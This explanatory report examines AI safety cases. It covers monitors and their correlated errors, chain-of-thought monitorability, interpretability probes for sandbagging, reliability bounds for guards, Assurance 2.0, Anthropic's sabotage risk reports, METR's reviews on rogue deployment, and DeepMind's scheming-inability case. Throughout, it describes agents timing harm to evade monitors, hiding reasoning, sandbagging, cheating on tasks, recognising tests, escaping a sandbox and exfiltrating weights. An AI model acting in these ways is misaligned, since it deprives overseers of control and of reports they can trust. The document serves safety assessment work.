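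Measuring the errors that two models share normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial way around this, which is to ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and nobody needs to know which statement is true. But if both consistently claim that 61 is larger, they share an error that the check misses. The check therefore gives only a minimum for shared error, while a safety case needs a maximum.

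These studies also measured ordinary mistakes. A misaligned agent that could predict what its monitor would miss might make fraudulent payments only in those cases. The correlation estimated from ordinary invoices would then be far too low. Tests with model organisms can show the size of this underestimate for the organisms tested, but not for a deployed model with unknown goals.

### Relying on the model's written reasoning

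Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads it can sometimes stop a harmful plan before the first action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that such monitors did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly.

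Chain-of-thought monitors depend on the model in a way that a payment limit does not. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the method would fail if a model's thoughts diverged from its actions. For the monitor to work, a model that plans harm must reveal the plan in its written reasoning, though that reasoning need not fully explain how the model works.

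For now, some evidence suggests that models would find it hard to hide such plans. In separate tests, OpenAI found that current models struggled to control their written reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, while longer reasoning and further training after the initial stage reduced it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint position paper from 2025, warned that written reasoning may be a fragile source of evidence and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A company that buys a model would therefore want to ask whether the developer trained its reasoning to look acceptable, which is a fact about the developer's methods.

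A model can also mislead a monitor without planning to deceive it, as Mythos 5 did when it reasoned as if the real internet were simulated. Its answers about its own conduct also changed with the audience. When Anthropic paused copies of the incident and asked about possible real-world harm, the model acknowledged that possibility 13 per cent of the time in response to ordinary follow-up questions and 27 per cent of the time when told that its answer was a private note.

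Other parts of a design may depend on the model without anyone having noticed. Li and colleagues compared AI agents with 116 mechanisms found in ordinary operating systems. The agents fully matched 11 and lacked 65. Some of the other 40 protected the system only if the model cooperated or did not bypass them. The researchers also found a permission monitor that received text the agent controlled, so the agent could influence the evidence used to judge it.

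### What interpretability has shown so far

Understanding a model's internals could in principle settle questions that outside tests leave open, such as whether the model is holding back or whether its reasoning matches its plans. This approach has had some successes. In the auditing game, probes correctly indicated deception in a deliberately underperforming model that transcripts and prompts had failed to expose. The team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had trusted the probes more. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes in place of the models' written answers, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent.

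Sceptics question what the probes detect. One probe that Soopal and colleagues tested separated a sandbagging model from the original perfectly, but it also flagged about 99 per cent of the examples from harmless models that had received similar training. The probe was detecting the extra training. Even if it flagged every example from a sandbagger, a flag would be only 1.01 times as likely for a sandbagger as for a harmless model, so testers would learn almost nothing from it. A better version, trained to distinguish sandbaggers from harmless models, met the researchers' standard on only one of five new training runs.

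The improvement that Gorbett and colleagues found came entirely from better accuracy. The probes' errors were about as correlated as the written answers' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25), so looking inside two models didn't provide two independent checks.

Those experiments used open models, most of them much weaker than the best commercial ones. The evidence from frontier models is more limited. In its investigation of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic used one tool that describes a model's internal activity in a paragraph of plain language, and another that scores how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The results were weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it, and that the internal research model was rationalising evidence so it could continue the task.

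Anthropic says both tools have serious limits. The first can produce fabricated claims, and the second produces only single-word scores. The company still treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence, but it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience with those methods. Yet written reasoning had already misled the company in its first account of the incidents.

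An interpretability tool doesn't have to explain a whole model to be useful. If other tests miss 10 per cent of sandbagging models and a probe independently misses half of them, only 5 per cent escape both, but somebody would have to show that the misses are independent. As of late 2026, these tools can give investigators leads and support conclusions reached by other means. They cannot yet put a reliable upper limit on what a frontier model might do, and a safety case that assumes a sandbox will hold needs that limit.

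### Which facts can people get from outside?

Here, "outside" includes training a model and measuring the result, since neither requires an explanation of its internals. Training requires access to the weights or a service that allows it. A company that rents the model for its email agent may have to rely on the developer to train it.

| What the safety case needs to know | Can outside tests establish it? |
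|---|---|
| The model's ability on tasks that someone can demonstrate | Largely, by training on correct examples under the test conditions |
| Its ability on tasks that nobody can demonstrate | No, because reinforcement learning may fail to bring it out |
| How often the model and monitor make the same ordinary mistakes | Yes, with enough cases whose answers are known |
| How often they would fail together if the model chose its moment | Only for model organisms |
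| Whether a monitor catches known misbehaviour from written reasoning | Yes, by replaying incidents and testing model organisms |
| Whether the reasoning of a later or larger model will be as revealing | No, so each new version needs new tests |

Interpretability can't yet answer the questions about the model that outside tests leave open. For payments, the company can do without those answers by using a card limit or a small verified guard. But the monitor for outgoing email may have to be another language model, so the company still has to assume that the agent won't find the messages its monitor would miss.

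## How much confidence can a safety case draw from design alone?

Even if nobody can explain the model inside a system, enough testing can limit how often the system might be doing harm. Suppose each run of the email agent has the same chance p of doing harm. The chance of n harmless runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

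(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

To show that the agent does harm in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 harmless runs and no harmful ones. A single harmful run would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the company would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no further harm, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. If the company repaired the agent after the harmful run, it would have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

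The bound also depends on the quality of the tests. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) require each kind of case to appear exactly as often in testing as in real use, and the testers to judge every result correctly. Under those conditions, they consider it feasible to show failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The first condition would be hard to meet for the email agent because nobody knows what forgeries it will receive next year.

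### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for software that lives depend on. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers who ran 10,000 copies side by side would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

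They also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one in a billion target after 23 fixes. But the later faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

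Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testers might be able to show a very low failure rate with a practical amount of testing if the system receives few inputs in real use and can be run much faster than real time. An agent that pays invoices fits this description quite well. If a run takes a minute, 1,000 copies could finish 3 million simulated runs in about two days, enough to support a harm rate of 1 in a million.

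Someone would still have to judge the results. A program can compare 3 million payments with the correct ones, but a person checking 3 million emails at one minute each would need about 25 years of full-time work. The simulated invoices would also have to resemble real ones closely enough to reveal a fault that appears once in a million runs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that very low failure rates are beyond the reach of testing. The even odds that Bloomfield and Rushby give for repeating a clean record illustrate the difficulty. If every harm rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand, then after n harmless runs

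P(n more harmless runs) = (n + 1) / (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

After 30,000 harmless runs, the company should therefore give itself only about an even chance of getting through another 30,000 without harm.

Prior knowledge of the system improves these odds. In their 2024 report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby describe engineers whose analysis of a system has made them 95 per cent confident that it has no dangerous faults. After n hours without failure, they can expect about 10n more. They can build up confidence in stages. A new aircraft system might need 1 billion safe hours over the life of a fleet, but only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are flying. Ten thousand hours of testing without failure would be enough to support that first year, and each safe year would then support the next.

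The tenfold gain depends on good reasons to think the system is free of faults, and nobody has such reasons for a large language model. Engineers can have them for a short program that checks payments, so it makes sense to ask how far confidence in that program can make up for uncertainty about the model.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby developed their answer after one of them had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system is about 100,000 lines of software, too complex for anyone to claim it has no faults. The station also has a much simpler, hard-wired system, and either system can shut down the reactor. Engineers can estimate how often the complex system fails. For the simple one, they can ask how likely it is to be *perfect*, meaning it will never fail dangerously however long it runs.

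The same reasoning applies to the email agent and its permission check, or guard. Let p(A) be the chance that the agent requests a harmful payment on a given run, and p(B) the chance that the guard is imperfect, meaning that it would let at least one harmful payment through. A perfect guard stops every harmful payment, so money can be lost only if the agent fails and the guard is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby also assume the worst about an imperfect guard, that it stops nothing. Then

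P(loss) ≤ P(agent fails and guard is imperfect)

= P(agent fails, given that the guard is imperfect) × p(B)

= p(A) × p(B)

The last line requires an independence assumption. The existence of a flaw in the guard must not make the agent any more or less likely to fail on a given run. This is reasonable for accidental failures, because the agent's mistakes vary from run to run while the guard either has a flaw or doesn't. If the agent requests a harmful payment in 1 run in 100, and the guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect,

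P(loss) ≤ 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

The company would need 300,000 harmless runs to show this by testing the whole system. It would need only about 300 runs without a harmful request to support the claim that the agent makes such requests in no more than 1 in 100 runs. The rest of the confidence comes from analysing the guard.

The multiplication is valid here because p(B) is the chance that the guard has any flaw at all. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would not be valid, because two complex systems tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

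The result is also an average over two different situations. In 40,000 runs, a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives an expected 0.4 losses. This average combines a 999 in 1,000 chance that the guard is perfect and no money is lost with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed and lets through as many as 400 harmful payments. A company that could survive a few losses but not 400 should give more weight to the possibility of a flawed guard than to the average.

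It's also hard to justify a figure such as 1 in 1,000. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using experience with similar earlier systems. But if the company relied on that history alone, the 3/n rule would require about 3,000 similar guards, all of them perfect, to support that figure. The figure will therefore be an expert judgement based on the guard's simplicity, proofs about its code and tests that found no failures. Even a valid proof leaves some doubt, because engineers may have proved the wrong property. A single dangerous failure in testing would refute the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole guard.

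Assessors also have to allow for mistakes that affect both parts of the system. If the agent fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what counts as fraud, they may have built the same misunderstanding into the guard. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the chance of such a shared fault:

P(loss) ≤ C + p(A) × p(B), approximately

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C in conventional safety systems. The British nuclear industry recommends the same figure as a limit on claims about shared faults, however good the evidence looks. With this value, the bound doubles to 2 in 100,000. Making a flaw in the guard ten times less likely then lowers the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000.

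C could easily be much larger for the email agent, because the agent and its guard both rely on the supplier list. A 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has put a false account on that list would alone be a hundred times larger than the product.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" guards. They also warn that an assessor's beliefs about the two parts will not be independent, so people need to choose the numbers carefully even when the formula is sound.

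### When the model looks for the guard's flaws

Unlike a nuclear reactor, a capable model might search its protection system for weaknesses, and so might a fraudster who writes the invoices that the model reads. Littlewood and Rushby were concerned with accidental design faults, but their derivation shows what has to change to account for a deliberate search.

The independence assumption no longer holds. A dishonest agent might request almost no harmful payments while it expects the guard to refuse them, and then request one on every run after it finds a gap. The 1 in 100 from testing would be no guide to its behaviour with a flawed guard. Without evidence about how well the agent can find flaws, the company has to assume that any flaw leads to harm on every run, which means setting the agent's failure rate to 1:

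P(loss) ≤ 1 × p(B) = 1 in 1,000

Over 40,000 runs, the chance that the guard is flawed is still only 1 in 1,000, but a flaw could now cost the company 40,000 payments instead of 400, a hundred times as many.

All the confidence now depends on the guard. Training the agent to make fewer mistakes would still save the company trouble, but it would not lower this bound. Only making a flaw in the guard less likely or adding another barrier would do that. A second guard would help because harm would then require flaws in both. But if each guard had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk would fall to 1 in a million only if the flaws were unrelated, and they would probably be related if both guards used the same supplier list.

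The company might hope to justify a value between 1 in 100 and 1. Suppose it planted 20 flaws in copies of the guard, and a model organism that was trying to steal exploited 5 of them. If the deployed agent had the same one in four chance of exploiting a real flaw, the bound would be 1 in 4,000. But the company could use that figure only if it had reason to think that the agent was no better at finding flaws than the model organism, and that the planted flaws were as easy to find as real ones.

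The corrected bound fairly measures the confidence that design alone can provide. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals, honesty or skill. For the email agent, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guard is flawed may be acceptable if the bank also caps the monthly loss, but that chance would be far too high for a system that could cause many deaths.

### Which evidence carries over to a new model?

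Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A traditional safety case assumes that the system stays the same after its assessment. When the model changes, the company using it has to work out which parts of its evidence still apply.

Test results depend heavily on the model. At 40,000 runs a year, the company needs nine months to collect 30,000. If its provider replaces the model every six months, the company gets at most 20,000 runs with each model, and the best bound it can reach from ordinary use is 1.5 in 10,000.

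The old runs still provide some evidence, because an updated model often behaves much like its predecessor. But if the company sees a 10 per cent chance that the update has made the agent dangerous, it cannot be more than 90 per cent confident that the new agent is safe, however many old runs it has. To be more confident, it needs either new tests or some other reason to believe that the relevant behaviour has not changed.

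After a model update, a proof that holds for every model, such as a noninterference proof, still applies as long as its assumptions hold, and a $2,000 card limit stays in force. The company has to check for new tools, permissions and connections, but it can do this without studying the new model.

The corrected bound has an advantage over the original when the model is updated. In p(A) × p(B), p(A) describes the model, so the company has to measure it again after every update. If the company sets p(A) to 1 from the start, no update can raise it. The chance that the guard contains a flaw also stays the same, as long as the guard has not changed and the model has no new way around it.

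When a new model replaces an old one, a guard's past success is weaker evidence than an analysis supporting the claim that the guard has no flaws, because a better model may find a flaw that the old one missed. Lee and colleagues want companies to link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. These measurements can show that a new model is behaving differently, but possibly not before it does harm.

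### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

A safety case can also fail because its argument is wrong, even if every test result and proof in it is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe Assurance 2.0, a method they developed to make safety cases more sceptical. Its central idea is that assessors should search for reasons to reject the argument and record what they find.

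A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that together guarantee it. For the email agent, the main claim might be that payments go only to approved suppliers. The smaller claims would be that every payment passes through the guard, that the guard refuses any account not on the supplier list, and that only authorised staff can change the list. Each smaller claim needs evidence.

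Anyone reviewing the case can raise a doubt, called a *defeater*, about any part of it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three main types. The first contradicts a claim directly, as a record of a payment to an unknown account might. The second challenges the quality of the evidence, for example because the testers' forgeries were easy to spot. The third is a reason the conclusion doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound, for example because the tests used last year's model.

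The email agent could use the unchecked tool for editing suppliers' bank details to change the list, and this possibility is a defeater for its safety case. The company would have to answer this doubt with evidence, such as proof that another control blocks those changes, or redesign the system. It could openly accept a minor remaining doubt as a residual risk, but it must resolve any other doubt before the case is finished.

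Assurance 2.0 also measures how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. One of its measures is

log [P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)]

As evidence that the guard works, a quiet year scores close to 0 if the agent never requests anything harmful.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors should accept the whole argument only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their decision. This standard encourages a thorough search, but it depends on the assessors' imagination and independence. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, because the team that builds a system has a strong motive to conclude that it is safe.

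### Putting numbers on confidence in an argument

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The claim was that a company could detect a new type of AI-assisted attack and take its system offline within seven days. The company would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the system down. Including the supporting assumptions, seven parts of the argument needed a probability.

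They combined the probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which assumes the doubts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a minimum for the overall confidence, even when the doubts are related.

For illustration, they gave the seven parts probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. The product method produced an overall confidence of about 0.17. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the other method produced a number below zero, which they rounded up to 0. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim by either method, a company would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part:

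0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

The requirement gets stricter as an argument gets longer. With 100 parts instead of seven, each would need about 99.95 per cent confidence. People can seldom justify that much confidence in a claim about the future, such as the claim that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day.

The researchers also tried to make such judgements more repeatable by having 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, act as a panel of experts. The panel estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber safety case was to be justified. Seven got estimates between 62 and 73 per cent, while the eighth, that models would scheme to defeat fine-tuning, got 19 per cent. Repeating the procedure gave similar estimates, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because copies of one model share its errors.

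These methods can also give careful work a lower score. Every additional claim that is in any doubt lowers the total, so a company that noticed the supplier-editing tool and added a claim about it would report less confidence than one that overlooked it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust for this by hand, but the adjustment is subjective. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

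Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparisons than for measuring overall safety. In their example, settling a doubt about whether the company would detect attacks raised the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while settling a doubt about whether the company would follow its shutdown procedure raised the total only to 0.20. A company with limited time could use this comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first.

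The results are less discouraging for a short argument about design. The claim that the email agent cannot ruin the company needs only three things to be true: the bank enforces the card limit, the agent has no other access to money, and the company can afford to lose the full amount. For 95 per cent confidence overall, we need about 98.3 per cent confidence in each, and engineers can check all three directly.

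Barrett and colleagues also note that a safety case might be stronger if several different arguments supported the same claim. If either of two arguments would be enough alone, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 per cent. The bound for a possibly perfect guard is strong for the same reason, but it loses that strength when a model's search for flaws means the two failures are no longer independent.

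### Hazards that nobody listed

These figures cover only the failures that somebody thought to include. If the company sees a 2 per cent chance that its safety case has missed a serious hazard, that chance accounts for almost all of its doubt. Reducing the chance of a flawed guard from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would lower the total doubt only from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent.

Experience in aviation supports this objection. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves and the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, engineers had not properly dealt with the danger that a single sensor might fail. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have helped if the requirements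 left out that danger.

The problem is probably worse for AI, because people are still discovering what the systems can do. Barrett and colleagues point out that companies can't estimate the risk of a truly new kind of attack in advance. A safety case may include a plan to monitor for new attacks, but nobody can be confident that the monitor will detect an attack unlike any seen before.

In reply, they suggest putting more weight on *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. The company does not have to foresee every fraud to know that it will lose at most $2,000 a month on the card. Permitting payments only to listed accounts also blocks many tricks that nobody has imagined, which a rule against known tricks would not do. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from nuclear power. A civil reactor core does not contain enough fissile material for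 a nuclear explosion, which is a much better argument than an estimate that the material is unlikely to come together in the wrong way.

This is a strong reply where a physical or financial limit covers all the harm that matters. It still depends on knowing every route to that harm, since a card limit doesn't restrict spending from a second account that the agent can use. The reply is also weaker when the damage can't be undone, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example. Limiting the email agent to ten messages a day does little to protect a trade secret, because the agent could send it to a competitor in a single message.

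A guard enforces only the rules people give it, but a well-behaved model might recognise and avoid a harmful action that no rule mentions. Claude Opus 5.5 may have done this in AISI's simulations. A company that wants to count this restraint in its safety case needs evidence about the model as well as the design.

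## How do published safety arguments divide the weight between design and model?

AI developers have started to publish safety arguments that rely on both a model's good behaviour and the barriers around it. These arguments seldom quantify how much each contributes. A reader can still find out how much a premise matters by removing it and checking what conclusion the remaining premises support.

Anthropic has published a series of these arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. *Sabotage* here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions there, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave nearly the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable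 model.

### Four claims and a set of safeguards

Anthropic makes four claims about the model:

1. The company's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous "coherent misaligned goals", which are harmful goals that a model would pursue consistently across many situations.
2. Tests, monitoring and interpretability work found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that investigation.
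4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult with the safeguards in place.

Claims 1 and 2 concern the model's disposition, and Claims 3 and 4 concern its capabilities. The safeguards are the design part of the argument. Anthropic limits outbound network traffic, which makes it harder to copy the model's weights to an outside server. Anthropic also runs some agents in sandboxes, and staff review code before it enters shared codebases. For most employees, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least 10 per cent of the model's code edits and commands.

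Anthropic calls these safeguards "relatively modest". It had not tested its monitors from end to end, and they covered only part of its internal use and none of its customers' use. The company then listed eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and judged how much protection came from the model's lack of propensity and how much from monitoring and related safeguards:

| Route | Lack of propensity | Safeguards |
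|---|---|---|
| Widespread underperformance in safety research | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security flaws planted for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Escape to an outside server | Moderate | Moderate |
| Unauthorised copies running inside the company | Moderate | Weak |
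| Sabotage at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Influence over decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

The safeguards never get a "strong" rating, and they don't get a higher rating than the model's disposition on any route. The table understates the role of capability, because Anthropic lists the model's limitations separately only where they directly block a route.

### What survives without each premise

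Without the safeguards, Anthropic could still argue that Opus 4.6 has no coherent harmful goals, because the evidence for that comes mostly from training and tests. But the company does not rule out a harmful goal that appears only in rare situations, and it relies on the safeguards to manage that risk. The "very low" rating would therefore have much less support for routes to harm that need only a few harmful actions, such as the model escaping to an outside server.

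If the safeguards are in place but the model does have coherent harmful goals, Anthropic's argument against a few dramatic acts of sabotage still holds. The company believes such acts would require a series of subtle, difficult steps, and that someone would probably catch Opus 4.6 before it completed them. The argument against widespread underperformance mostly fails, because it relies primarily on Claims 1 to 3.

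A simple calculation shows what the monitor can add. If it checks a random tenth of actions and recognises every harmful one it checks, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching a single harmful action. Its chance of catching at least one of 22 is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

The real monitor does somewhat better because it also checks earlier actions in the same session. Underperformance would take far more than 22 actions, but each could look like an ordinary mistake, so checking more of them might not help.

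Removing the capability premise would weaken the argument most, because the evidence of good goals and the safeguards both depend on the model being fairly bad at hiding its plans and deception. If Opus 4.6 could plan and deceive without leaving traces, a version with harmful goals could have passed the tests, so the clean results in Claim 2 would be weak evidence of good goals. The same skill would help it get past the safeguards.

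Removing the interpretability work would probably matter less. Anthropic says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw definitive conclusions from them, and it treats interpretability as one source of evidence among several. Researchers also used knowledge of the internals to alter the model's internal activity and suppress signs of test awareness, and they ran most of the important tests with and without this change.

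### METR's doubts about the tests

METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, read the unredacted argument and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the overall risk is very low but not negligible. It accepts Claims 2 and 4 and mostly accepts Claim 1, but is "uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't hide harmful goals (Claim 3).

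METR's main worry is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic relied heavily on AI-generated scenarios, and METR expects that Opus 4.6 can recognise many of them as artificial. If a model with harmful goals behaved well whenever it recognised a test, it would be almost as likely to produce clean results as a harmless model. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often recognition occurs and how much it changes behaviour.

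METR had also seen misbehaviour that made it doubt how much the tests had caught. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different test software and cheating-detection methods for the two models. Cheating on a task is much less serious than sabotage, but METR thinks that other, possibly more severe, misbehaviour could have escaped notice too.

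METR also objected to the evidence on capability. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. It said the follow-up might have pressured them.

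Anthropic had better evidence from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 16 per cent of the time when the model wrote no reasoning. But in METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 sometimes evaded monitoring competently with its reasoning switched off, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to do the same.

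These doubts concern the premise that supports the others. METR considers the argument weaker for underperformance, poisoned training data and government decisions, the same three routes on which Anthropic gave the model's disposition a "strong" rating.

METR agreed with the overall rating partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record would look the same if the model was waiting for a better opportunity or quietly underperforming. Anthropic did not monitor outside customers' use specifically for sabotage and depended on people to report it.

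The review was not fully independent either. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although in the event METR only reworded one minor point.

### Similar ratings for different reasons

Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, rates the risks of sabotage and of help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The weapons argument cannot rest on the model being unable to help, because Opus 4.6 has extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. It depends much more on design, including classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time, vetting of users who are exempt from them, and rewards for people who find ways around them. For a third risk, automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on the model being far from able to do the work alone.

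An argument that relies on design can be wrong in a different way. When Anthropic gave the weapons rating, its contractor platforms had already been without biological filters for months because of the lapse that The Next Web described.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models, though the company considered it the best-aligned model it had produced. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the risk was "generally due to their increased capabilities". If both judgements are right, the improvement in alignment was too small to make up for the increase in capability.

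Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), goes through the claims in the August report one by one. Anthropic concluded that the claims still supported its earlier rating of "very low", but it had become less sure of its argument and wrote that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low".

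The August report divides the risk into three factors:

expected harm = chance of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that mitigations fail to prevent

The chance of misalignment depends on the model's disposition, and the share of harm that gets past the safeguards depends largely on design. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has an undiscovered harmful goal, and that a tenth of the resulting harm would get past the safeguards. With these invented figures, the expected harm is 1/100 × 1/10, or a thousandth of the harm that such a model would cause without safeguards. If all the safeguards failed, the expected harm would be ten times higher.

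If the model were also good at acting covertly, its clean test results would be weaker evidence about its goals, and the chance of a harmful goal might rise to 1 in 10. The safeguards might then stop nothing, in which case the expected harm would be 1/10 × 1, a hundred times the original figure. Anthropic's first claim in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

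Anthropic also comes close to estimating what design could do alone. It considers mitigation of catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely" if harmful goals were active across a wide range of situations and nobody knew. thezvi argues that even this is too optimistic, because misalignment that had escaped detection would probably escape mitigation too. This is a good objection to safeguards that depend on someone noticing a problem. Anthropic, for example, found the intrusions by its own models only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. The objection applies less to a limit on outbound traffic, which slows the theft of weights whether or not anyone suspects the model.

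### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored them.

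It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. *Means* are the harmful actions that agents could carry out, *motive* is whether they might attempt them, and *opportunity* is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. These correspond closely to capability, disposition and design, but opportunity also depends on an agent's skill, as the escape from OpenAI's sandbox showed.

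METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments withstand strong security and monitoring.

An agent needs all three to succeed, so reliable safeguards alone would have ruled out small rogue deployments, even if the agents were capable and badly disposed. METR did not find that the safeguards were reliable enough to do this. Its reassurance about robust deployments rests on the agents' limited abilities relative to the security they would have to survive. METR expected that reassurance to weaken as the plausible robustness of rogue deployments increased substantially within months.

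Unlike METR's review of Anthropic's argument, this report was not subject to a company veto. But each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its unpublished information, and could redact or anonymize that information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence how much each company's safeguards contributed.

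### An inability argument with a hidden design premise

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It set out to show that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining it with the Assurance 2.0 method. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes it, the argument has two premises:

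- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own position and surroundings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or lacks sufficient situational awareness.

The argument would still hold if the model gained only one of these abilities, but it fails if severe harm doesn't require both. DeepMind supported the stealth requirement with the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. This claim is about design, because a model needs exceptional stealth only if the oversight would catch anything less. So an argument that seems to be entirely about the model depends on how well the company's controls work.

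The reviewers found this claim poorly supported and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause both incidents, without stealth.

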